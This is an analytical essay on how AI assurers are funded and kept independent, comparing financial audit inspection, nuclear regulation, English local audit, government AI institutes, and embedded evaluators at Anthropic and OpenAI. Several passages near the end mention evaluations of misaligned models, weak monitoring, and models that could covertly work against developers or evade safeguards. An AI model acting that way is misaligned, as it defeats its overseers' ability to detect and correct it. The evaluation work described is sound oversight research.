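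Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports these figures and puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the four firms' 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

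Auditors may have improved, or the board or the SEC may have removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. The post argues for the second explanation but calls it speculative. The firms had been improving for two years, and the PCAOB's previous leadership had published a staff study of their progress. This time the board published no such explanation, and the reports came out in August instead of March. The law keeps drafts and appeals confidential, so outsiders cannot compare what inspectors wrote with what the board published.

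Other changes suggest lighter supervision. The PCAOB planned to close the office that represents investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). It has proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Law360). By mid-May 2026, it had published no inspection report on a Canadian firm that year, according to *It’s almost June. When will the PCAOB publish another Canadian audit inspection* (Ellis, 2026).

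The new leadership would describe this as repair. Christina Ho, a former board member, has complained of unchecked spending and inefficient inspections (Ho, 2026, *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*). In November the board created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, which could let them inspect more (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*).

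That last plan would make the audits the PCAOB inspected look better than the rest if audit teams could predict its choices from the internal assessments. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams can often predict which audits their own firm will check, and concentrate their effort on those.

Corrections to company accounts over the next few years should help show which explanation is right. If they stay rare, the 8% figure will look more believable. A researcher with Aobdia's access and freedom to publish could find out sooner.

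### What AI assurance can borrow

Financial auditing provides the best evidence that public oversight can improve the work of inspectors paid by the companies they inspect. The PCAOB not only approves audit firms but also chooses individual audits to review and publishes the failures it finds. Congress also removed much of the consulting income that auditors could lose by being strict. Reforms to medical device and aircraft certification have some similar features, such as surprise visits and outside control over who may do the inspections, but their effects are much less certain.

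Companies still paid their checkers under all three reforms, so the reforms can't show how much more the checkers would have improved if that had ended. The Gujarat experiment is still the better evidence on that question. Supervision also moves part of the problem from the checkers to their supervisor. TÜV depended on manufacturers for its business, and the PCAOB depends on the SEC, which can replace its board. No private client of an auditor has ever had that kind of power over the auditor's inspectors.

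AI assurance would also have to build much of what these fields already had. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in finance, health, the environment and other fields. Nearly all had specific standards, and all gave the auditor some access to confidential information. An inspector of accountants can check the file against the accounting rule and decide whether the evidence was sufficient. An inspector of AI audits may find that the assurer used a reasonable method but another assurer would have used a different one, and have no rule for deciding which is right.

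A public body's tests can also miss an important problem for years. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition systems but did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers had exposed the problem, according to Raji and colleagues. It then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A supervisor enforcing the earlier standard would have passed an assurer that did not test for these differences.

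Legal liability for AI assurers is also mostly missing. The women with PIP implants could at least sue a notified body that had duties under EU law and enough money to make a claim worthwhile. A patient whose cancer the X-ray model missed might not know that an assurer had approved the model, and the assurer's contract is normally with the vendor. Until legislators settle what an AI assurer owes such a patient, supervisors would have to hold assurers accountable with less help from the courts than they get in certification and financial auditing.

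Public oversight could start small. If AI assurers carried out 400 compulsory audits a year and a supervisor rechecked 5% of them, about the same share as the PCAOB inspects at the largest firms, the 20 rechecks would cost €1.5 million at the €75,000 assumed earlier for a back-check. The supervisor would also need lawyers, investigators and the power to suspend a firm.

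## When the state pays

An AI assurer that relies on government money doesn't have to please a vendor, but it depends on politicians, much as the American audit inspectors do. That dependence can lead to funder capture in four ways. The ministry that pays may also be promoting AI. The assurer may fear losing its next grant. The ministry may decide what gets published. A new minister or government may end or redirect the work, whatever the assurer has found.

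The inequality F > p × D applies here too. Suppose a firm has a grant of €400,000 a year from a health ministry to test the X-ray model, and hopes to renew it for three more years, worth €1.2 million. The ministry has just promised the model to every hospital. If an honest report on the portable machines raises the risk of losing the renewal by 25 percentage points, it costs the firm an expected €300,000, the same as the honest report to the vendor in the earlier example.

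The bigger difference is in the chance of detection. A regulator can order a back-check when a vendor pays for a false pass, but a ministry that wants a favourable report has little reason to order one. If the chance of detection falls from 5% to 1%, the expected cost of a €2 million fine falls from €100,000 to €20,000.

A health ministry has to treat the patients whose cancers an AI model misses, so it has reasons that the vendor lacks to want an accurate assessment of the model. Those reasons are weaker for a ministry whose main job is to promote AI.

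### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the standard example of an agency that promoted what it regulated. In 1954 Congress told it to continue the nuclear weapons programme, encourage private nuclear power, and protect the public from the hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" in a short history of nuclear regulation. They were hard to separate partly because the people who understood how reactors fail were often those developing them, which is also true of frontier AI today.

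The AEC tried a partial separation first. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, but both sides of the agency still answered to the same five commissioners. Critics in the 1960s complained that the agency's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak.

The AEC also kept bad news quiet. In 1964 and 1965, scientists working for it updated an earlier estimate of the damage a major reactor accident could cause. Reactors had become much larger and the new figures were much worse, but the AEC did not publish them, and they became public only in 1973. In the early 1970s, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. Utilities were ordering many reactors at the time, and the AEC tried to settle the question without a public argument. It ended up holding long public hearings, where some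 researchers from its own laboratories criticised its safety rules.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that the same agency should not both promote and regulate it. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission. The official historians Wellock and Boyle (2025) record that the NRC and a separate energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975.

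It is harder to show that the split made reactors safer. The accident at Three Mile Island happened four years later, and the presidential commission that investigated it found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. This isn't very surprising, since many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC.

Supporters of nuclear power have a different complaint. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear website, says many observers consider the loss of a single agency for research, development and regulation a turning point for the industry. People blame a regulator responsible only for safety when there is an accident, but seldom when a power station is never built. In 2024 Congress ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

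### Growth and safety in one ministry

British ministers describe AI assurance in terms of both safety and growth. In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called AI a unique chance to boost growth and raise living standards. Computer Weekly quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presenting a report by the AI Security Institute as evidence that would help "unlock its benefits for growth". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority".

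Parliament has similarly mixed aims. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls for independent verification of developers' safety claims, and also for Britain to make the most of its potential to export AI assurance. An export industry needs foreign customers, and many of the largest possible customers are AI developers.

The comparison with the AEC has limits. The AEC licensed reactors, while no British ministry licenses frontier models, so a captured official has fewer approvals to give. But the state has a financial interest in the industry because it funds a unit that backs British AI companies. An assurer on a government grant could find a serious fault in one of those companies' products.

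When DSIT was broken up, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute stayed together in the Cabinet Office. In September, a letter from the committee chair Chi Onwurah, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), addressed Narayan as a minister in both departments. The break-up looks a little like the 1974 split, but it is closer to the AEC's 1961 arrangement, with separate staff under the same leadership.

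Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had written the government's AI action plan. He had since taken a global lobbying role at the AI developer Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called the conflict clear and asked what safeguards existed, but did not allege that Clifford had influenced any grant. Clifford could stay out of decisions that affect Anthropic, but a researcher who wants public money to look for faults in Anthropic's models might still consider proposing something else.

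### Do government grants keep organisations quiet?

Most research on this question concerns charities and campaign groups. Critics of President George W. Bush's plan to fund religious organisations' social services expected the recipients to stop criticising the government for fear of losing the money. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) tested this with two sets of American data. One was a 1998 survey of 1,236 religious congregations, which asked about activities such as registering voters and lobbying officials. The other followed non-profits in Minneapolis–St Paul over several years.

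The study found no sign that government money silenced the organisations that received it. They were either more politically active than the others or about equally active. The study covered organisations whose main purpose was not political advocacy (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2004), which makes them a better comparison for assurance firms than campaign groups would be. But only about 3% of American congregations received government money for social services at the time, so the results for congregations rest on a small group.

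A later European study, *Does government funding depoliticize non-governmental organizations?*, found instead that organisations spent less on lobbying when a larger share of their budget came from governments, and the effect was substantial. It used the EU's Transparency Register, in which organisations that try to influence EU policy declare their budgets and lobbying spending. The study lists five earlier works, including one by Chaves and colleagues, which suggested that government funding can encourage political activity.

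Both results could be right. A charity that runs a homeless shelter on public money has a good reason to lobby for more of it, so grants and political activity could rise together. A Brussels organisation that gets most of its income from the European Commission may already have easy access to officials and less need to pay for lobbying. Neither study randomly assigned the grants, so the organisations that won public money may already have differed from the rest.

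These studies measure the amount of political activity, not its content, which is the bigger problem for assurers. A charity might spend €50,000 a year on lobbying both before and after it wins a grant, but switch from attacking the ministry's policy to asking for a larger budget for it. Its spending would be the same even though the ministry had lost a critic. A null result is therefore only mild reassurance that an assurer wouldn't leave a single finding out of a report.

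A Gujarat-style experiment would be much more informative. Researchers could recheck the work of state-funded assurers near a renewal and of assurers whose funding is secure, then compare the two groups' accuracy. Nobody appears to have done this.

Some threats have also been explicit. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Cutting Edge of Exclusion* reports that in the mid-1990s Congressman Ernest Istook tried to ban political activity by non-profits that received any federal funds. In 2003, the US health department wrote to providers of Head Start, a federal preschool programme, indicating that lobbying was illegal political activity. Non-profits mostly fought off such efforts, which suggests that grants don't always make recipients timid. But an assurance firm with ten staff has fewer allies to help it resist than a national network of preschools does.

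### Control over publication

An honest, financially secure assurer can still have no effect if the government withholds its reports. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

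There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A detailed report on how well a model finds weaknesses in hospital computers would help criminals choose a model. But a government can withhold the dangerous details and still publish its conclusion.

Control over publication also lets a government mislead people without changing any report. Suppose the centre finishes ten reports, four of them unfavourable to American developers, and officials release only the other six. Each published report is accurate, but readers see no unfavourable results when the true figure is four in ten. A rule that keeps all ten secret is less misleading, but it gives buyers no information.

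Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. No one has identified an altered finding, but that would be hard to do while the centre publishes nothing.

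The rules for testing are not fully public either. The White House declined to release key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the freedom of information law.

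### England's Audit Commission

England has decades of experience with a public body choosing auditors. From 1983 the Audit Commission appointed an auditor to every local council, either one of its own staff or a private firm, and set the fee. The council paid the fee but could not choose its auditor, much like the factories whose audits the big brands arranged.

Auditors appointed in this way could reach very unwelcome findings. One of them, John Magill, investigated Westminster City Council, which had sold council homes in marginal wards to bring in people more likely to vote Conservative. In 1996, while the Conservatives governed the country, he found the council's former leader, Dame Shirley Porter, and several colleagues guilty of wilful misconduct. In 2001 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against Porter and her former deputy and restored a liability of about £27 million.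 A council choosing its own auditor would probably not have picked one this persistent. But this is only one case and doesn't show how the average auditor behaved.

In 2010 a new government announced that it would abolish the commission, promising savings of £50 million a year. The commission closed in 2015. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company that the Local Government Association set up, took over the appointments. Councils may now choose their own auditors, but nearly all let PSAA do it.

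Fees had already started to fall. The commission cut them by up to 40% in 2012, when it passed its own auditors' work to private firms, and PSAA's contracts cut them by a further 23% from 2018. Meanwhile the work was getting harder. Some councils had bought shopping centres and offices that were difficult to value, and the accounting regulator was demanding more thorough audits after several corporate collapses. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished only 5 of 467 audits for the latest financial year, and 918 opinions were overdue, including those from earlier years.

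In autumn 2024 the government set deadlines for each year's audit. Auditors who lacked enough evidence by then had to "disclaim" their opinion, stating that they could not reach one. In a March 2026 statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the local government minister, Alison McGovern, said the deadlines had "successfully cleared the backlog". They did so partly because auditors closed late audits without giving an opinion. PSAA's *Audit Contract Monitoring Report 2023/24* warns that it may take several years after a disclaimer before an auditor can give a clean opinion again. Alison Ring, public sector director at the accountancy body ICAEW, said in its *Government paves way for much needed Local Audit Office* that councillors could not have confidence in the numbers they use to hold their authorities to account.

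This history is poor evidence against publicly appointed auditors. PSAA went on choosing them for nearly every council, and few people blame the backlog on auditors who wanted to please councils. The system had too few auditors to do the work properly and on time. The LGA, which represents councils, says the causes are complex, so low fees were probably only part of the problem.

But a shortage of audit capacity can do as much damage as a lack of independence. A council with disastrous investments benefits at least as much from a missing audit as from a lenient one. If Gujarat's pool had paid auditors 25,000 rupees instead of 45,000, random assignment would still have stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors, but the auditors would have lost money on every honest audit.

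The savings didn't last, either. After its 2022 tender, PSAA told councils to expect fees to rise by about 150%, so a council that had paid £40,000 would pay £100,000. A ministry that assigns assurers to AI vendors could also set fees too low, because a low fee is easy to announce and nobody may notice the missing work for years.

England is now rebuilding a central body. A law that received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 provides for a Local Audit Office, and PSAA's staff should move there by April 2027, according to PSAA's *May 2026 update* (2026). The UK government's *Local audit reform* (2025) strategy gives it five duties:

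- coordinate the system
- manage the audit contracts
- take charge of the code that auditors follow
- oversee the quality of audits
- report on local audit.

The UK government also plans to employ some auditors publicly, as the old commission did, according to its *Local Audit Transition Plan*. This should help if private firms again find the fees too low. But the office will judge the quality of audits it arranged itself, so a report that criticises an audit firm may also expose a mistake in the office's own contract. Ministers chose the office's first chair, Bill Butler, and a later government could abolish this body too.

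### The British and American institutes since 2025

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept testing frontier models. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the Security Institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. It warned that such systems could themselves threaten national security.

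The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models, including those of American companies, for dangers such as cyberattacks, but its duties now included defending those companies against burdensome foreign rules.

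In 2026 both institutes saw further changes:

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Unchanged | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Leadership | Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September | One director dismissed within days in April, the next resigned in July |
| Budget | An extra £120 million announced in October | $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's |
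| Place in government | Moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office | In the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |

Chris Fall, the American director who resigned, had been in the post for three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, became acting head. The centre's new name follows a presidential directive of 29 September telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026). The new name may do little harm by itself, but losing two directors in four months is more serious because a new head may cancel a long study before it produces anything.

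The British institute has had more money and steadier support, but little legal protection. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* mentioned reports that the government planned to make it an arm's-length body by law, which ministers would fund but not run day to day. By November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety, and ministers could move the institute to another department again.

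A foreign government can also disrupt a state-funded assurer's work, and the assurer can lose access to models for reasons unrelated to its honesty. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers because it wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). No one has suggested that a particular British finding provoked the request.

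### Choosing topics and altering findings

Governments have a good answer to some of these complaints. Voters elected them, and voters may reasonably want their taxes to pay for tests of whether a model helps terrorists before tests of whether it treats job applicants fairly. An institute that spent public money on whatever its scientists found interesting would be accountable to almost nobody. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee believes that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

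This is a strong argument for letting ministers choose topics, but it gives them no right to change the results. A useful test is whether the funder would have made the same decision before seeing any findings:

| Decision | Made without regard to a finding? | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute stops focusing on bias, 2025 | Apparently yes, and in public | Topic |
| US centre stops publishing reports on leading models, 2026 | Unclear | Publication |
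| AEC withholds its new accident estimates, 1965 | No | Publication of a known result |
| Health ministry asks an assurer to soften its finding on portable machines (invented) | No | The finding itself |

A decision about which topics to fund is hard to judge when it follows a finding. Suppose the health ministry reads a draft on the X-ray model in March and announces in April that it will fund only cybersecurity tests from now on. The ministry may be trying to bury the draft, or it may have planned the change since January. To tell which, outsiders need to know when officials first saw the draft and when they first discussed the new priority. If officials began planning in January and didn't see the draft until March, the ministry has a good defence.

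A government's choice of topics can pass this test and still do harm. If no state body checks hiring software for bias, a biased product may stay in use for years. But anyone can see that the subject is missing, and can vote against the minister who dropped it or look for another funder. Readers of a softened report have no reason to do either, because they don't know it was softened.

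## Philanthropy, company money and industry levies

Some evaluators can operate without government funding or paying clients. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. Its staff have spent weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and have published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to the company. Public funding has to be compared with donor funding of this kind, as well as with vendors hiring their own auditors.

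### METR's donors

METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also says, in *Why donate?*, that it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction.

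That rule seems to have been looser once. In an older forum post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes (writing as elizabethbarnes), apparently described a policy that allowed some gifts from such employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

METR also gets some public money. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. The donor list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much losing any one donor would hurt METR.

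Donations fund METR and leave it fairly free to choose its subjects. Developers still decide what it sees, and what it may publish depends on the terms it can negotiate with them. Developers also give METR a lot of free use of their models, which it would otherwise have to buy or do without.

Non-profits differ on what company money they will accept. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, lists paid projects including model evaluations for the developer xAI in 2025, a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and consultations for the British government.

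Donors probably interfere with publication less than governments do. METR published three assessments of Anthropic in October and November 2026, when the US government's testing centre had stopped publishing its research.

But donors can share an outlook, and twenty who do can leave the same funding gaps as one ministry. Several of METR's supporters, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, care a great deal about the risk of a global catastrophe from AI. If an evaluator asked them for money to test the chest X-ray model on portable machines, they might all reasonably decline because missed cancers in one hospital wouldn't be a global catastrophe. They could also all lose interest in the same year. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the job.

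### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some donors have also invested in the companies that METR assesses. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees doesn't cover investors.

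Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $2 million a year and owns $500 million of shares in a developer. A harsh report that lowers the share price by 1% costs the donor $5 million, more than two years of donations. The evaluator's director can be aware of this even if the donor never complains.

There is no sign that either man has tried to influence METR, and someone who mainly wanted to protect an investment would be unlikely to pay people to look for faults in it. Having many donors also makes METR less dependent on each one. If METR can't remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose it in the assessment concerned. Still, a public grant avoids this particular problem, unless the state has also bought shares.

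### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six members and Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

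Anthropic isn't paying METR for this assessment work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the first assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included some fifteen staff interviews. Anthropic contributed free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. If each person costs METR $300,000 a year, the labour cost about $160,000.

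So charities are paying to inspect a company that could easily afford the inspection itself. This means METR doesn't depend on fees, but it leaves METR less money for research that no company would fund.

METR has no fees at stake, but it could lose access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, though a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

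Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. This is a fair point about a small field in which people share offices, friends and former employers. A government grant wouldn't remove these ties, since the same people would probably receive it.

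Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and more limited publishing rights than METR. SecureBio belongs to the consortium that advises the European AI Office on biological risks. SecureBio could therefore have to help a regulator judge a model whose developer also uses its services.

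### What METR found and what Anthropic withheld

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

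The three reviewers had read the internal version of the risk report, which included some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review doesn't show how the October arrangement works, because METR wrote it under older, worse terms. The reviewers did not have employee-like access, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

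The two assessments of 5 November are better evidence on deep access. Both dealt with how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

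This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Over the year its terms had changed a good deal:

| METR's work in 2026 | Company's power over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Each company approved the release of its non-public information | METR noted the redactions that mattered |
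| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post | METR disclosed the condition |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Veto and redaction | Anthropic used neither |
| Assessment of faster research at Anthropic, November | Redaction | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The first two rows come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and a note on independence that METR (2026) attached to its evaluation.

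Anthropic's formal power shrank between October and November, but it withheld much more, probably because of the subject. METR had been looking at the details a rival would want, and Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a decent reason, including for safety, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement for much of the argument. It is as if the assurer of the X-ray model could tell hospitals that the model misses too many cancers on some machines, but not which machines or how many.

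Even so, the finding about faster research prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access there too. The agreements that followed, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

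| Assessor | What it examines | Who pays | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR's donors, under its general policy | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | No published results on internal-only models |
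| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Unclear | Needs confirmation to publish what employees tell it |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's usual practice suggests that it may be paying in the two unclear cases. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's general approach. A summary by Stan Ventures reports that assessors get either money or subsidised computing, and that payment never depends on the result. As with the Illinois audits, though, the company still chooses whom to hire next time.

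Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each team member and decides any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

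The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep important findings from the public. If Transluce found that the released models were honest and the internal one was deceptive, the public would read only about the released models. The committee would know about the deception, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But if an engineer informally tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

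Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat, where they might learn of things they hadn't thought to ask about. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

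Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. Apollo soon used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The narrower scope could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

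### A fund that the companies share

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared AI Assessment Fund. They put each company's capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare these payments with what large listed American companies pay for financial audits.

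The fund, not the companies, would select and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators could evaluate the same company only for a set period. The arrangement closely resembles the central pool in Gujarat, except that contributions would be voluntary.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, already has a smaller fund, the AI Safety Fund, which it launched in 2023 with a little over $10 million from member companies and philanthropists. The fund pays for research, such as better ways of testing models. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran it until the Forum took over. Koivula and Tlaie want the Forum to bring together the founding members of the new fund and provide its first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund.

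A shared fund stops a developer from dismissing an evaluator that fails its model, but the developer can still leave the fund. If five companies each contribute $30 million and one leaves after a bad report, the fund loses a fifth of its income. The members also share an interest in lenient standards, even when they compete on everything else. An evaluator that annoys one developer in an ordinary market may lose a contract, but under a voluntary fund, an evaluator with a costly new test could annoy all the members at once.

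Companies still control access to their models unless membership of the fund obliges them to grant it. The founding agreement could include that obligation and give evaluators the right to publish. Developers would accept such terms much more readily at the start, before any of them knows whose model will fail first.

### A compulsory levy

A legislature could stop companies from withdrawing their funding by making the contribution compulsory. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, is already funded by a similar fee. In a hypothetical example, five developers with combined AI revenue of $120 billion a year pay a levy of 0.05% of that revenue, and each must have three audits a year at $3 million per audit.

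| Developer | AI revenue | Levy | Cost of its three audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $25 million | $9 million |
| B | $40 billion | $20 million | $9 million |
| C | $20 billion | $10 million | $9 million |
| D | $8 billion | $4 million | $9 million |
| E | $2 billion | $1 million | $9 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $60 million | $45 million |

The remaining $15 million would pay for five back-checks at $1.5 million each and leave $7.5 million for administration and a reserve. If the developers passed on the whole cost, a customer with a $20 monthly subscription would pay one cent more.

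The large developers subsidise the small ones here. A pays nearly three times the cost of its own audits, while E pays a ninth of the cost of its own. A would surely object. The reply is that the public needs E's models tested as much as A's, and that without the subsidy E might have to choose between paying for an audit and employing several engineers.

Revenue is an awkward base for a levy, though. E may earn $2 billion while spending $10 billion on computing to train a very dangerous model. A levy of 0.05% on capital spending, as in the proposed AI Assessment Fund, would charge it $5 million instead of $1 million. Such a levy tracks risk more closely but takes more from a company that is losing money. AI revenue is also hard to measure when a company builds AI into its search engine or office software, because its accountants can decide how much of the income to attribute to AI.

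The rate shouldn't be fixed in law for years at a time. If A's revenue halved, a fixed rate would bring in $47.5 million, which would cover the audits but only one of the back-checks and almost no administration. It would be safer for the legislature to define the base and set a ceiling, and for a public board to approve a budget each year and divide it among the developers. The rate would then rise to about 0.063% to raise the same $60 million from the remaining $95 billion.

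The board should also pick the evaluators, ideally at random from those qualified for each test. Random selection won't make much difference at first because only a handful of evaluators are qualified, and conflicts of interest may rule out some of them. METR would have to decide whether levy money counts as money from AI companies. The companies provide the money but can't withhold it, so accepting it seems consistent with the purpose of METR's rule, if not its wording.

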